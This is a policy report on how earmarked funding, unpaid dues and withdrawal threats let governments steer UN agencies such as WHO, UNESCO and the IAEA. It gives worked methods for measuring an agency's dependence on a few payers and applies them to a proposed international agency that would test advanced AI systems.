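# Earmarked Funding and Withdrawal Threats as Levers over UN Agencies, and What They Mean for an International AI Agency

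## How UN agencies are paid and how a member leaves

On 22 July 2025 the United States announced that it would leave UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, at the end of December 2026, as UN News reported in *UN laments US withdrawal from educational and cultural agency* (2025). Its reasons included the agency's 2011 decision to admit Palestine as a full member, according to the Daily Mirror's *United States withdraws from UNESCO*. UNESCO's members had made that decision by vote, and each member, including the United States, had one vote.

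A government can also use money to influence an agency. Earmarking means giving an agency money that it may spend only on a purpose the donor names, so the donor can choose what gets done without winning a majority vote. A threat to leave can influence the agency's decisions, because members who go ahead with a choice the government dislikes risk losing its dues, its gifts and any staff or laboratories it lends. A government can also stay a member and withhold its dues. In late January 2026 the UN Secretary-General warned of "imminent financial collapse" at the United Nations because members had not paid. *Cut to the Quick* (Hendra, 2026) attributes the overwhelming majority of the debt to the United States, which was still a member.

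### Who decides and who pays

The World Health Organization (WHO) is a fair example of how an agency sets its programme. Under its constitution (*Basic documents*, 2020), the Director-General drafts the budget, a board of 34 people reviews it, and the World Health Assembly, where each member state has one vote, approves it. The Director-General and staff, together called the secretariat, carry out the work and may not take instructions from any government. UNESCO has much the same structure, with a General Conference that meets every two years and a board of 58 states.

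Each member has one vote, but members owe different shares of the budget. On the scale the UN uses for its regular budget, the largest payer owes 22 per cent and the smallest 0.001 per cent. On a budget of $100 million, the largest payer would owe $22 million and the smallest $1,000.

As decolonization brought in new members, countries of the Global South came to hold a comfortable majority in the UN General Assembly. The Global Observatory's *Why UN Financing Matters For Effective Multilateralism* (2024) attributes the Western policy of freezing assessed budgets, which began in the 1980s, partly to a wish to counter that majority. Finance ministries may also have simply disliked the growing bill. In the UN's development funds, donors also moved from unrestricted contributions to tightly earmarked ones. Together, these changes moved money beyond the control of a majority vote.

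A threat to leave makes sense only against a UN body that has its own members. WHO and UNESCO are specialized agencies, which are treaty-based organizations with their own members, budgets and governing bodies, linked to the United Nations by agreement. UNICEF, the children's fund, and the UN Development Programme are among the funds and programmes, which the General Assembly created and which have no separate membership. A government that dislikes UNICEF's work cannot leave it but can give less, because all contributions to UNICEF are voluntary.

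The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has members, dues and a treaty, as the specialized agencies do, but it is formally a "related organization". The General Assembly's agenda names it separately from the specialized agencies. Its finances still look much like theirs.

### Where a dollar goes

*Budgetary and financial situation of the organizations of the United Nations system* (UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination, 2024) sorts revenue into assessed, voluntary core, earmarked and other, and counts in-kind contributions separately. Following a dollar of each type into WHO shows how they differ.

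An assessed contribution is the share of an agency's regular budget that a member must pay under an agreed scale. At WHO, the World Health Assembly approves the budget, WHO bills each member for its share, and the Director-General spends the money on the approved programme. Each member has the same formal say over how the money is spent, however much it pays.

Agencies can use voluntary core contributions much like assessed dues. Each government decides for itself whether to give the money and names no purpose for it, so the secretariat can spend it on anything in the programme. Unlike with dues, the government may give nothing the following year and owe nothing. In this report, "core funding" covers both voluntary core contributions and assessed dues.

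Earmarked funding is money given for a purpose that the donor and secretariat agree on in advance, such as one disease or one country. The donor generally gets a separate report on how the agency spent it. If WHO has plenty of money for polio and too little for nutrition, it cannot spend funds earmarked for polio on nutrition. Under Article 57 of the WHO constitution, the Assembly or the board may accept a gift only if its conditions are acceptable to them and fit the agency's objective and policies, but using this check means turning money away. Some earmarks are less restrictive than others. OECD's *Building an evidence base on good multilateral funding* treats money for a theme, or for a fund that several donors share, as more flexible than money for a single agency's project.

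When a government contributes to WHO in kind, it spends the money itself, on the salary of a scientist it lends or on a laboratory that runs tests for the agency. The government decides whom to send and which equipment is available. If it ends this support, WHO has no money from the contribution to reallocate, so it has to buy a replacement or drop the work.

Since 1977 governments have supported the IAEA's inspection work through national support programmes, of which there were 23 in 2023. When these programmes give cash, they usually earmark it. The IAEA lets outside money support research and training, but it must pay for the inspections themselves from its regular budget, according to Mayhew and Kirsten's *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process*.

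The last category, other revenue, includes interest and fees for services. It is small at WHO but can provide nearly all of an agency's income. The World Intellectual Property Organization, which charges fees for international patent applications, received $553 million of its $584 million in revenue this way in 2023.

The funding mix varies widely between bodies. The shares below are from the Board's figures for 2023. The Universal Postal Union (UPU) is the specialized agency that coordinates international mail.

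| Organization | Assessed | Voluntary core | Earmarked | Other revenue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | 15% | 7% | 77% | 1% | $3.3 billion |
| UNESCO | 34% | 7% | 38% | 20% | $847 million |
| UPU | 39% | 0% | 35% | 26% | $117 million |
| IAEA | 56% | 0% | 40% | 4% | $819 million |
| UNICEF | 0% | 15% | 80% | 5% | $8.9 billion |
| Whole UN system | 20% | 9% | 61% | 10% | $67.6 billion |

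About 22 cents of each dollar WHO received in 2023 was core funding, and 77 cents was earmarked by donors. At the IAEA, members' dues still made up more than half of funding.

These shares exclude in-kind contributions. UN organizations recorded $2.2 billion of them in 2023, two-thirds at the World Food Programme, while the IAEA recorded $14 million. These values are a poor guide to how much an agency depends on the contributions, because an inexpensive test that only one laboratory can perform may be harder to replace than a shipload of donated food.

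The pattern held in 2024. Tamonan (2026), in *Inside the shrinking income of the United Nations*, counts $41.4 billion in earmarked money that year, against $5.3 billion in unearmarked gifts and $13.8 billion in assessed dues. The United States supplied $14.3 billion, which is about 21 per cent of the system's $68.3 billion. (Tamonan's own figure of 30.6 per cent fits only if the base is voluntary contributions.)

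### How members split the bill, and what happens when one does not pay

Agencies usually adapt their scale of assessments from the UN's own, which UN members vote on. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) passed by 157 votes to 5, with 2 abstentions, and covers 2025 to 2027.

The calculation starts with each country's share of world income, then deducts for debt and for low income per head. The UN General Assembly kept the rate for the low-income deduction at 80 per cent, applied to the percentage by which a country's income per head falls below the average. A country with half the average income per head is 50 per cent below it, so its share falls by 80 per cent of 50 per cent, or 40 per cent. The last step is to apply limits, so that no state pays less than 0.001 per cent of the total, none of the least developed countries pays more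 than 0.01 per cent, and no state pays more than 22 per cent.

An agency with fewer members than the UN has to raise these shares so that they total 100 per cent. The International Organization for Migration (IOM) does this with what it calls an equation factor. For example, if an agency's members account for 96 per cent of the UN scale, it divides each share by 0.96, so a state at 2 per cent on the UN scale pays about 2.08 per cent. WHO also adjusts the UN scale for its own membership, and its Assembly approves the result every two years, according to WHO's *Assessed contributions*.

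If a member that pays 22 per cent of an agency's dues leaves, the others must raise their payments by 28 per cent or run the agency on 78 per cent of the previous dues. After the United States gave notice that it would leave WHO, the secretariat drew up draft assessments for 2026 using what WHO calls the "78% model".

Arrears are assessed contributions that are due and unpaid, and the standard penalty is loss of the vote. The *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022) denies a UNESCO member its vote in the General Conference once it owes more than its combined dues for the current year and the year before, unless the Conference accepts that the failure to pay was beyond the member's control. A member that owes $10 million a year and pays nothing would owe $20 million in the second year, which equals the limit, so it could still vote. In the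 third year it would owe $30 million and lose its vote. The United States stopped paying in 2011, after UNESCO admitted Palestine, and lost its vote in the third year, 2013.

A member can keep its vote under this rule by letting two years' dues build up and then paying one year's worth every year. Its arrears never cross the limit, but the agency stays permanently short of the money.

WHO leaves more to political judgement, since its Assembly must decide whether to suspend the vote of a member that fails to pay. Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's* reported that member states agreed in May 2026 to suspend the American vote from May 2027 if some $280 million in dues for 2024–25 remained unpaid. Iran had caught up on its debts and kept its vote. At the IAEA, a member more than two years behind on its dues can lose its vote.

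Some members pay late without meaning to pressure the agency. Think Global Health reports that 46 WHO members besides the United States failed to pay their 2025 dues within the year. Withholding differs from ordinary lateness because it comes with a stated or obvious demand, which can't be identified from the accounts alone. Suspending a member's vote is also a weak penalty against a large payer, because the government loses only one vote out of nearly 200, while the missing money can leave the agency unable to pay its staff.

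### How a member leaves

A government leaves a UN agency in stages, and it can halt the process during most of them. It may start with a withdrawal threat, a statement that it will leave unless something changes. It then gives formal notice, usually in a letter to the head of the agency. The state remains a member during the notice period and leaves when that period ends. Some governments later rejoin.

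Political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas counted 387 withdrawals from intergovernmental organizations between 1914 and 2022, and found that half of the withdrawing countries later returned to the same organization (Good Authority, 2026). The United States left UNESCO in 1984 and again under the first Trump administration, rejoined each time, and is now in the notice period for a third withdrawal.

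Under the wording of UNESCO's withdrawal clause, the length of notice depends on when in the year a government gives it. Withdrawal takes effect on 31 December of the following year, so a government that gives notice in January remains a member for almost two years, and one that does so in late December remains for just over one. The American announcement of July 2025 left about 17 months. In 1995 the General Conference adopted an amendment fixing the period at 24 months, but it needed acceptance by two-thirds of the member states and had still not entered into force when UNESCO published the 2022 edition of its Basic Texts. A state that leaves still owes its debts to UNESCO. Until its withdrawal takes effect, it also keeps any seat it holds on the Executive Board, so it can help shape a budget that it does not intend to pay for.

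Other agencies have different withdrawal terms. Under the constitution of the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), as reproduced in the legal database Garant's *Article XIX. Withdrawal*, a member cannot give notice during its first four years. After that, notice takes effect one year after the member gives it, and dues are payable for the whole calendar year in which it takes effect.

The notice period also gives both sides time to bargain. In December 1984 the US Secretary of State confirmed the US exit in a letter to UNESCO's Director-General, reproduced in *The United States Withdrawal from UNESCO*. He wrote that the evidence that could have persuaded Washington to rescind its notice was "not present", which implies that enough change during the year might have kept the United States in. *U.S. Withdrawal from the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO)*,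 by the Congressional Research Service, lists the three grounds given for the October 2017 notice: mounting arrears, the need for fundamental reform, and anti-Israel bias. The United States itself owed the arrears, which shows that withholding funds can become a reason for leaving.

Some agencies' constitutions have no withdrawal clause. UNESCO's had none until 1954, and WHO's still has none, which is one source of the legal dispute over the American exit from WHO. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point to the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets a state withdraw if all the parties agree, or if circumstances essential to its original consent have fundamentally changed. Some legal scholars doubt that the convention always permits withdrawal. This doubt seems to matter little in practice, since von Borzyskowski and Vabulas know of no organization that has refused to let a member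 leave.

When a government threatens to leave an agency, the other members have to estimate how much they would lose and how likely it is to go. Suppose the government pays 22 per cent of a $300 million budget, or $66 million a year. If the others think there is a one in three chance that it will leave if they refuse its demands, refusing has an expected cost of $22 million a year in dues, not counting the government's voluntary contributions and the staff it lends. A long notice period reduces the harm by giving them time to find other money, and the expected cost is lower still if the government is likely to return.

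### What an AI agency would be

In this report, an AI agency is a proposed intergovernmental body that would assess advanced AI systems for its member states. None exists as of December 2026. To do the work itself, it would need testing capacity, meaning specialist staff, tools, computing and access to the models. National testing institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already do this kind of work, and borrowing capacity from two or three of them would be quicker and cheaper than building a new laboratory. Their help would be a contribution in kind. Each institute would still answer to its own government, which could decide which models the institute tested for the agency and could withdraw the institute's help if the government left the agency.

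## How to measure an agency's dependence on a few governments

An agency's published accounts and scale of assessments contain most of what an assessor needs to estimate roughly how much it depends on a few governments. The easiest calculations are the least informative, so it makes sense to start with them and then do the harder ones.

### Earmarked share and largest payers

The earmarked share is earmarked revenue divided by total revenue. For WHO in 2023, it was 77 per cent. Voluntary contributions made up 84 per cent of revenue, so dividing by them alone would give 92 per cent. Total revenue is the better base because it shows how much of the agency's whole income the governing body cannot redirect.

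The next step is to calculate the combined shares of the largest payer, the top two and the top three. FAO's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2026) lists the United States at 22.0 per cent of dues, China at 20.0 and Japan at 6.9, so the totals are 22, 42 and 49 per cent. Most agencies that use the UN scale will have similar totals.

Shares of dues can badly misrepresent dependence when dues are a small part of an agency's income. The United States owed 22 per cent of WHO's dues, but dues were only 15 per cent of WHO's revenue in 2023, so American dues supplied about 3.3 per cent of the total (0.22 × 0.15). That figure understates WHO's dependence on the United States because it leaves out gifts. The same table therefore has to include them for each payer. The Congressional Research Service's *IAEA Budget and U.S. Contributions* (2021) estimated total American support for the IAEA at $200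 million a year, of which dues made up only a little over half.

### The effective number of payers

A concentration index takes account of every payer. The assessor writes each payer's share as a decimal, squares it and adds up the squares. Economists use the same sum, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. Its inverse is the effective number of payers, which is how many payers contributing equal amounts would give the same index.

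If four governments pay 25 per cent each, the index is 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25, and the effective number of payers is its inverse, 4. If one pays 70 per cent and the other three pay 10 per cent each, the index is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52, and the effective number falls to 1.9. The agency still has four payers, but it is about as exposed as if it had two equal ones.

Calculating the IAEA's scale takes one extra step. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) lists the largest payer's base rate for 2026 as 25 per cent. The agency multiplies the UN rates of nearly all other members by 0.96196 to bring the total to 100 per cent. FAO's rates are close enough to the UN's to use as the starting point.

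| Payer | IAEA base rate | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.0% | 0.0625 |
| China | 19.2% | 0.0370 |
| Japan | 6.7% | 0.0044 |
| Germany | 5.5% | 0.0030 |
| United Kingdom | 3.8% | 0.0015 |
| France | 3.7% | 0.0014 |
| Other 174 members | 36.1% | 0.0007 to 0.0134 |
| Total | 100% | 0.111 to 0.123 |

The sum of squares for the last group lies within a range. It is smallest if all 174 members pay the same, and it cannot exceed the figure for a group in which every member pays as much as France. Across that range, the effective number of payers is between 8.1 and 9.0, so an agency with 180 members has dues about as concentrated as those of an agency with eight or nine members paying equal dues.

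Concentration has increased. The Congressional Research Service lists China's share of the IAEA's dues as 11.6 per cent in 2021, and the same method gives an effective number between 9 and 11 for that year. The American share hardly changed, so nearly all the increase comes from the growth in China's share.

The final assessments differ slightly from the base rates because some members still pay a reduced share of the cost of safeguards, the inspections that check whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. Other members make up the difference. This is probably why published estimates of the combined American and Chinese share are 45 per cent, although the two countries' base rates add up to 44.

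### Months of cash

An assessor can estimate how long an agency could run without new income by dividing its cash by its monthly spending, but the result can easily mislead. By this measure, the IAEA had about 15 months of cover at the end of 2024, yet eighteen months later it was about two months from running out of cash. The 15-month figure is based on the IAEA's *The Agency's Financial Statements for 2024* (2025), which lists €931.4 million in cash and investments at the end of the year and €747.8 million in expenses for the year.

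This is partly because the total includes money donors gave for particular projects, which the agency can't use for salaries elsewhere. It also includes dues that some members had paid in advance for the following year. Many members pay late in the year, so a total taken at the end of December makes the agency's cash position look better than it usually is. A better measure is unrestricted cash at its lowest point in the year.

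How long an agency's cash lasts also depends on how much of its income has stopped. Unrestricted cash that covers two months of spending would last eight months if only a quarter of income were missing (2 ÷ 0.25) and everyone else paid on time. An endowment like the one proposed for the IAEA would lengthen both periods.

### Each payer's share of each function

All of these figures are averages over a whole budget, so they can miss a single function that depends on one government. For example, the United States was the only funder of WHO's global measles laboratory network, but this was hard to see from WHO's budget. Finding such cases requires repeating the calculation for each function.

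Suppose an AI agency spends $90 million on standards, meetings and administration, and five governments split the cost equally. The agency also relies on $10 million of model testing, all done by government A's national testing institute.

| Function | Cost | A's share | Effective number of payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards, meetings, administration | $90 million | 20% | 5.0 |
| Model testing | $10 million | 100% | 1.0 |
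| Whole budget | $100 million | 28% | 4.8 |

Measured across its whole budget, the agency seems to have almost five equal payers, yet A could stop all of the agency's testing. The example also assumes that the accounts include a price for A's in-kind contribution. If they leave it out, as they often do, A's share of the budget falls to 20 per cent and the figures no longer show the dependence. The right price is what it would cost the agency to replace the work.

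The IAEA's accounts allow a partial version of this exercise. Safeguards take €172 million, or 39 per cent, of the €439 million that members owe in dues for 2026. The agency is supposed to pay for safeguards inspections from dues, though members have given extra for some, such as monitoring Iran's compliance with the 2015 nuclear deal. In 2021 the Congressional Research Service reported that the agency's nuclear security work, which protects material from theft and sabotage, depended mostly on voluntary contributions. If the United States withheld its dues, inspections would be affected first, while a cut in its voluntary contributions would reduce funding for other programmes.

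### The IAEA's cash crisis of 2026

The IAEA had nearly run out of money before, in September 2023, when its Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the board that members owed more than €200 million and that within a month he would be unable to pay salaries. World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns* reported that 44 per cent of members were in arrears, including the major donors. Grossi thanked the American ambassador for letting the agency use some money "in a creative way" to get through the month. So the United States, which was probably among the late payers, was also deciding whether the agency could use other funds to cover the gap.

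That crisis passed. The IAEA collected 97 per cent of its 2024 dues, and at the end of that year unpaid dues totalled €48.8 million, or 11.5 per cent of a year's assessment.

The problem returned in 2025, and in November Grossi reported a serious cash shortage caused by late dues, according to the European Union's *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Any Other Business* (2025). All EU members had paid in full. Unpaid dues in the 2025 accounts came to €124.2 million, which the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026) called unprecedented and nearly a third of the year's assessment.

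Members' dues for 2026 were payable around the start of January. When the board met in June, more than half the members had not paid, including some of the largest, and Grossi said the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. The European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) credits the secretariat with finding savings, including in staff benefits. The secretariat was already working within a zero nominal growth budget, which stays the same in cash terms while prices rise.

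The agency did not shut down in August. *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, a 9 September column in the Korea Times by the nuclear specialists John Carlson and John Tilemann, describes inspections continuing at Iran's Bushehr power plant and members gathering in Vienna for their annual meeting. But it calls the crisis ongoing and attributes it to late payment by the United States and China. It says such delays force the agency to reschedule some work and drop some entirely. The savings in staff benefits are the only specific cut these accounts record, and it is unclear who paid enough to keep the agency running past August.

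It is also unclear how far the United States was using its dues as a lever. The Congressional Research Service traces some of the delay to payments the United States deferred in the 1980s, which leave about 70 per cent of its IAEA dues a year behind. The United States pays that portion of each calendar year's bill from a budget that begins only in October of that year. Because the US share is 25 per cent of all dues, the IAEA must wait until autumn for about 17.5 per cent of its dues, or about two months of its regular budget, even when relations are good.

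Other evidence looks more like a choice to withhold money. In September 2025 the State Department planned to carry $95.7 million for international organizations' dues into the next financial year. By May 2026 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (2026) had released $131,000 of it and left the rest unallocated. The money was for many organizations, so the figures don't show how much the IAEA would have received. In October, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) described funding restrictions on two leading nonproliferation agencies, presumably the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

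### Whether dues are safer than gifts

Many people who work on UN finance consider assessed money safe and voluntary money precarious. The IAEA's 2024 figures fit that view. Voluntary contributions fell by €34.3 million, largely because donors gave less for work in Ukraine, while assessed revenue rose by €8.4 million.

The 2025 figures do not fit it. Unpaid dues grew by €75.4 million that year, more than twice the fall in gifts in 2024. A reader of the revenue table could miss this, because the IAEA counts dues as revenue when they fall due, whether or not the member has paid.

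Unpaid dues remain a debt, and most of the IAEA's late money eventually arrived. Carlson and Tilemann think the threat of losing the vote has been enough to prevent prolonged default. But the two-year limit still allows long delays, since a country with a 25 per cent share can fall behind by half of the agency's annual budget before losing its vote.

Governments can also choose among agencies when they pay dues, much as donors do. The State Department's *Congressional Notification Transmittal Letter* (2025) shows which dues the United States planned to pay in September 2025. It planned to pay all of the $33.3 million it still owed the IAEA for that financial year and all of the $20.7 million it owed the OPCW. It planned to pay FAO 66 per cent of what it owed, and to pay none of the $269.6 million it owed to the UN regular budget.

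Being on the favoured list gave the OPCW little protection. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the agency was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because of unpaid American dues. Its head told staff that operational activities would pause in December, and work to destroy banned munitions in Syria was at risk.

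The United States attached conditions to money it already owed the UN. In August 2026 it told Congress that it intended to pay $725 million towards the regular budget, and the State Department made the payment conditional on continued reforms and spending cuts, according to Dunyo IA's *U.S. Plans to Pay 725 Million Dollars Toward Debt Owed to UN* (2026). The money seems to have arrived, because the American debt to the regular budget was $2.04 billion in May, and Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026) puts it at $1.31 billion on 30 September, almost exactly $725 million less.

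Dues are safer than gifts because the payer cannot choose the project and still owes any dues it hasn't paid. But they are no more reliable as a source of short-term cash, so an agency that relies on them needs a reserve large enough to cover its biggest payer's usual delay. The IAEA has a Working Capital Fund for this purpose, but its members finance that too, so enlarging it means asking members, including those that pay late, for more money.

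### Willingness and speed of replacement

None of these measures shows whether a payer is willing to use its leverage. China's share of the IAEA's dues is approaching that of the United States, and both countries pay late, but the sources that describe China's late payments don't mention any demand attached to them. Carlson and Tilemann call both countries' delays bullying, which seems too strong without evidence of what either government wanted in return.

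A government's payment record across agencies is a rough test of whether it is withholding money deliberately. If it pays every agency late, the cause may be its budget calendar, but if it pays some in full and others nothing, it is choosing between them. By 31 August 2026, neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had paid FAO anything for the year, so one agency's records can't show why a government hasn't paid. The State Department's September 2025 list is much better evidence because it shows how one government sorted its bills on a single day.

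Another flaw in the concentration index is that it improves when the largest payer leaves. Without the United States, the IAEA's effective number of payers would rise from between 8 and 9 to between 9 and 12, even though the agency would lose a quarter of its dues. An assessor should therefore calculate the index before a departure and never treat a later rise as a recovery.

How quickly an agency could replace a government's contribution matters at least as much as the contribution's size. If the United States left the IAEA and took its 25% of the budget with it, the other members would have to pay a third more to restore the budget. Even willing members might need a year to do so, because the General Conference normally votes on the next year's budget each September and approval takes a two-thirds majority. Skilled staff, such as the IAEA's roughly 800 trained inspectors, take longer to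 replace than money.

For each function, an assessor can compare how long the agency would need to replace the supplier with how much notice the supplier must give. If a government must give 12 months' notice before withdrawing its laboratory, and a new laboratory would take 30 months to build, the agency faces 18 months without the laboratory's tests, however much cash it holds.

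## How earmarked money changes what an agency does

If donors have earmarked most of an agency's income, its governing body cannot redirect that money. The agency may still do the same work it would have done otherwise, since the donors may be paying for things its members wanted anyway. To find out whether earmarking has changed the work, an assessor has to look at what happens between programme votes and how much core funding the agency can move during that time.

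### From one programme to the next

Suppose the members of an AI agency approve a $100 million programme. It includes $40 million to test whether models can help with cyberattacks, $30 million to test whether they can help with biological weapons, and $30 million to collect reports of AI accidents. The agency has $40 million in core funding and must raise the rest. Donors give $45 million, earmarking $34 million for the cyberattack tests, $10 million for the biological weapons tests and $1 million for the accident reports.

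The agency is $15 million short. If it divides its core funding in the proportions the members approved, cyberattack testing gets a quarter more than they wanted and accident reporting gets less than half of what they wanted. If it instead moves all its core funding out of cyberattack testing, it can pay for 85 per cent of what they wanted in each area, and the donors' preferences no longer affect the balance of the work.

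This solution fails when core funding is small. Suppose the agency has only $15 million in core funding, and donors give $70 million in roughly the same proportions as before. Cyberattack testing then gets more than its approved budget before the agency adds any money of its own, and the other two areas get just over half of theirs.

| Area | Approved | $40m core, divided in approved proportions | $40m core, moved to fill gaps | $15m core, moved to fill gaps |
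|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | $40m | $50m | $34m | $53m |
| Biological weapons | $30m | $22m | $25.5m | $16m |
| Accident reports | $30m | $13m | $25.5m | $16m |
| Total | $100m | $85m | $85m | $85m |

Real agencies have less freedom than this because core funding also pays for their administration. At WHO it covers administrative costs and programmes that might not have found money elsewhere, according to Clinton and Sridhar (2017), in *Who pays for cooperation in global health?*

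WHO's members, meeting as the World Health Assembly, have approved all planned spending since the 2014–15 budget, including the part that gifts will pay for (Reddy, Mazhar and Lencucha, *The financial sustainability of the World Health Organization*). But approving a budget doesn't raise the money, and donors can give more than the members approved. For 2020–21 the Assembly approved $5.8 billion, and WHO received $8.0 billion because of the pandemic. Most of the extra went to emergencies and polio. None went to base programmes, which cover WHO's main health priorities (Iwunna, Kennedy and Harmer, *Flexibly funding WHO?*, 2023).

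An agency hires people where it has money to pay them. FAO's regular staff can cover only about a quarter of its planned work, so when it receives earmarked money it has to recruit consultants, which can take six months. The budget of its Argentina office rose from $5 million to $82 million from one year to the next, and staff there worried that donors would give nothing more unless the office produced results quickly.

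Once an agency has hired these specialists, it has a reason to keep raising the same kind of money. WHO built up a large polio operation with funds from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, a partnership it belongs to. Iwunna and colleagues recount that in 2017 WHO's members noted "with great concern" how far it relied on this money, and asked the Director-General for a plan to protect important staff and facilities as the initiative wound down. The initiative's budget has since begun to shrink. *Polio can still be eliminated* (Herkewitz, 2025) reported that it was due to fall by 30 per cent from 2026.

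Agencies shrink or stop work that no donor has chosen to fund. FAO officials give the example of a country that wants help with farming and fisheries, but the only willing donor cares about fisheries, so FAO expands its fisheries work. When Russia invaded Ukraine, the World Food Programme received earmarked money for Ukraine while funding for its response to the war in Tigray, Ethiopia, ran out, and it had to use unearmarked money to continue that work. It had closed its Ukraine office in 2018 for lack of work, so it had to find warehouses and suppliers there during the war.

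The last step is drafting the next programme. A secretariat that has just failed to fund accident reporting has an obvious reason to request less money for it next time, or to describe it in terms that donors like. There is less evidence for this step than for the others. Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng warn in *WHO's 'Investment Round'* that WHO's priorities might change if it has to present its work to donors as an investment. Third World Network, an advocacy group, complains that WHO's new programme budget sidelines the social and economic causes of ill health. Neither shows that donors caused a particular change in a draft. FAO staff describe a milder effect, in which they fit projects under the agency's strategic themes after donors have funded them. They also credit donors with pushing FAO into useful work within its mandate that it would not have started itself, such as on climate change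 in South America.

Donors can also influence a programme while it is running. By 1994 many of WHO's earmarked programmes had their own management committees with seats for donors, according to *Strengthening the WHO in the pandemic era*. A government with a seat can influence the programme's decisions without persuading the Assembly.

The International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency that lends for rural projects, seems to have had less trouble with earmarks than FAO or the World Food Programme. Donors refill its core fund every three years, and its board approves every project, including earmarked ones. Even so, its officials think it is unrealistic to turn down earmarked money.

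### Why donors earmark

Earmarked money passes through an agency with many members, but a single donor chooses its purpose. It is a cross between multilateral aid, which many governments direct together, and bilateral aid, which one government gives directly to another. *Who Sets the Global Health Research Agenda?* (Sridhar, 2012) calls this "multi-bi" financing, a term that also covers money for newer bodies with narrow purposes, such as Gavi, which pays for vaccines in poor countries, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria.

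Sridhar thinks donors use multi-bi financing mainly to control agencies more tightly. It lets them pursue their own goals without a vote of the governing body and make further payments depend on results. They can also track the money more closely than they could at WHO, whose powerful regional offices make its budget hard to monitor.

Disagreement among members strengthens these motives, because a government that disagrees with the majority may be paying for work it opposes when it gives core funding. *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* (Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg, 2023) traces much of the growth in earmarking to differences among members that widened after the Cold War. Donors began to use aid for more purposes, including promoting democracy and preventing migration, and China's rise added to the disagreements. Parliaments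 and auditors at home were also asking what their government's money had achieved, which is hard to show with core funding because the agency pools it with other members' money.

Agencies also encouraged earmarking. Their number grew faster than aid budgets, so they competed for money and set up trust funds to attract it. These funds hold donations for a stated purpose.

Donors keep some work to themselves even when they can earmark the money they give to an agency. *Multi-bilateral aid for disease control* compares funding across diseases and finds that donors sent more of their money through multilateral agencies for large, complex problems, but were reluctant to delegate work on the problems that most affected their own populations. If governments treat AI the same way, they may fund an agency generously to study risks abroad but run the tests that matter most to their own security themselves.

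With an earmark, a donor can choose the subject of a project fairly easily but still have trouble controlling how staff carry it out. Sridhar and Woods (2013), in *Trojan Multilateralism*, found that incentives attached to gifts were redirecting WHO and the World Bank. But staff still knew far more about the work than any single government did, and donors still found it hard to check what staff were doing.

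### The Gates Foundation's grants to WHO

The most detailed public record of one donor's earmarks concerns the Gates Foundation, which provided 9.5 per cent of WHO's revenue between 2010 and 2023. *Who's leading WHO?*, published by researchers at Queen Mary University of London in BMJ Global Health in October 2025, covers every grant to WHO that the foundation lists on its website for 2000 to 2024, sorted by disease, health issue and activity. CIDRAP's *WHO too reliant on funding from donor organizations, paper argues* reports that the researchers started with more than 36,000 grants, of which 640 had gone to WHO. Those 640 were worth $5.5 billion.

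The journal's publisher, BMJ Group, gives these totals from the study:

| Purpose | Amount | Share of grants by value |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious diseases | $4.5 billion | over 80% |
| Polio | $3.2 billion | almost 60% |
| Vaccine programmes and related projects | $2.9 billion | over 50% |
| Strengthening health systems | $37.4 million | 0.7% |
| Water and sanitation | $11.8 million | 0.2% |

The categories overlap, since a grant for polio vaccination counts under infectious disease, polio and vaccines. Non-communicable diseases, such as cancer and heart disease, got less than 1 per cent, although they cause 74 per cent of deaths worldwide. Malaria and HIV kill many more people than polio does, but CIDRAP lists only $297 million for mosquito-borne diseases, mostly malaria, and $240 million for sexually transmitted infections, mostly HIV.

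The foundation earmarked all of its grants to WHO, according to Kennedy and Thakrar, who analysed an earlier version of the data covering 1998 to 2022.

The researchers say the foundation's preferences do no harm where other funders pay for what it leaves out. They do harm when no large donor wants to pay, which creates what the researchers call a "pocket of poverty" in WHO's budget. To find one, an assessor has to add up all donors' grants, because any single donor's grants will look lopsided. A government that funded only heart disease, for example, would have a very lopsided record at WHO but would be filling a gap.

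The foundation's choices on polio mattered a great deal to WHO as a whole. It supplied 56.5 per cent of the agency's polio funding in 2022 and 2023, so it could have halved the programme by stopping its gifts.

WHO disputed part of the criticism in its reply to CIDRAP. It said that skills and facilities built for one disease can help with others, and if so, the 0.7 per cent for health systems is too low. A laboratory that a polio grant paid for may also test for measles, but the researchers' method would count the whole grant as polio. The foundation replied that governments should be WHO's main funders and that it hoped its own share would shrink. The researchers themselves put most of the blame on governments, which for four decades failed to raise their dues in line with WHO's needs. (In 2022 members agreed to raise them gradually.)

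The Gates Foundation's grants show how earmarks direct money within an agency, but they are not evidence that governments use earmarks to pressure one. The foundation is a private donor with no vote in the World Health Assembly and no membership to give up. A government could combine an earmark with a vote, a board seat and a threat to leave.

### What the extra control costs

Earmarks may also affect how well an agency does its work. To measure this, Heinzel and colleagues compared earmarked and core-funded projects at the World Bank, the African, Asian and Caribbean development banks, and IFAD, using 7,571 projects approved between 1990 and 2020. They counted a project as earmarked if any of its money was earmarked. Each lender's own evaluators had rated how well the lender did its part, and the researchers put these ratings on a six-point scale. They also controlled for differences between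 countries, sectors and years.

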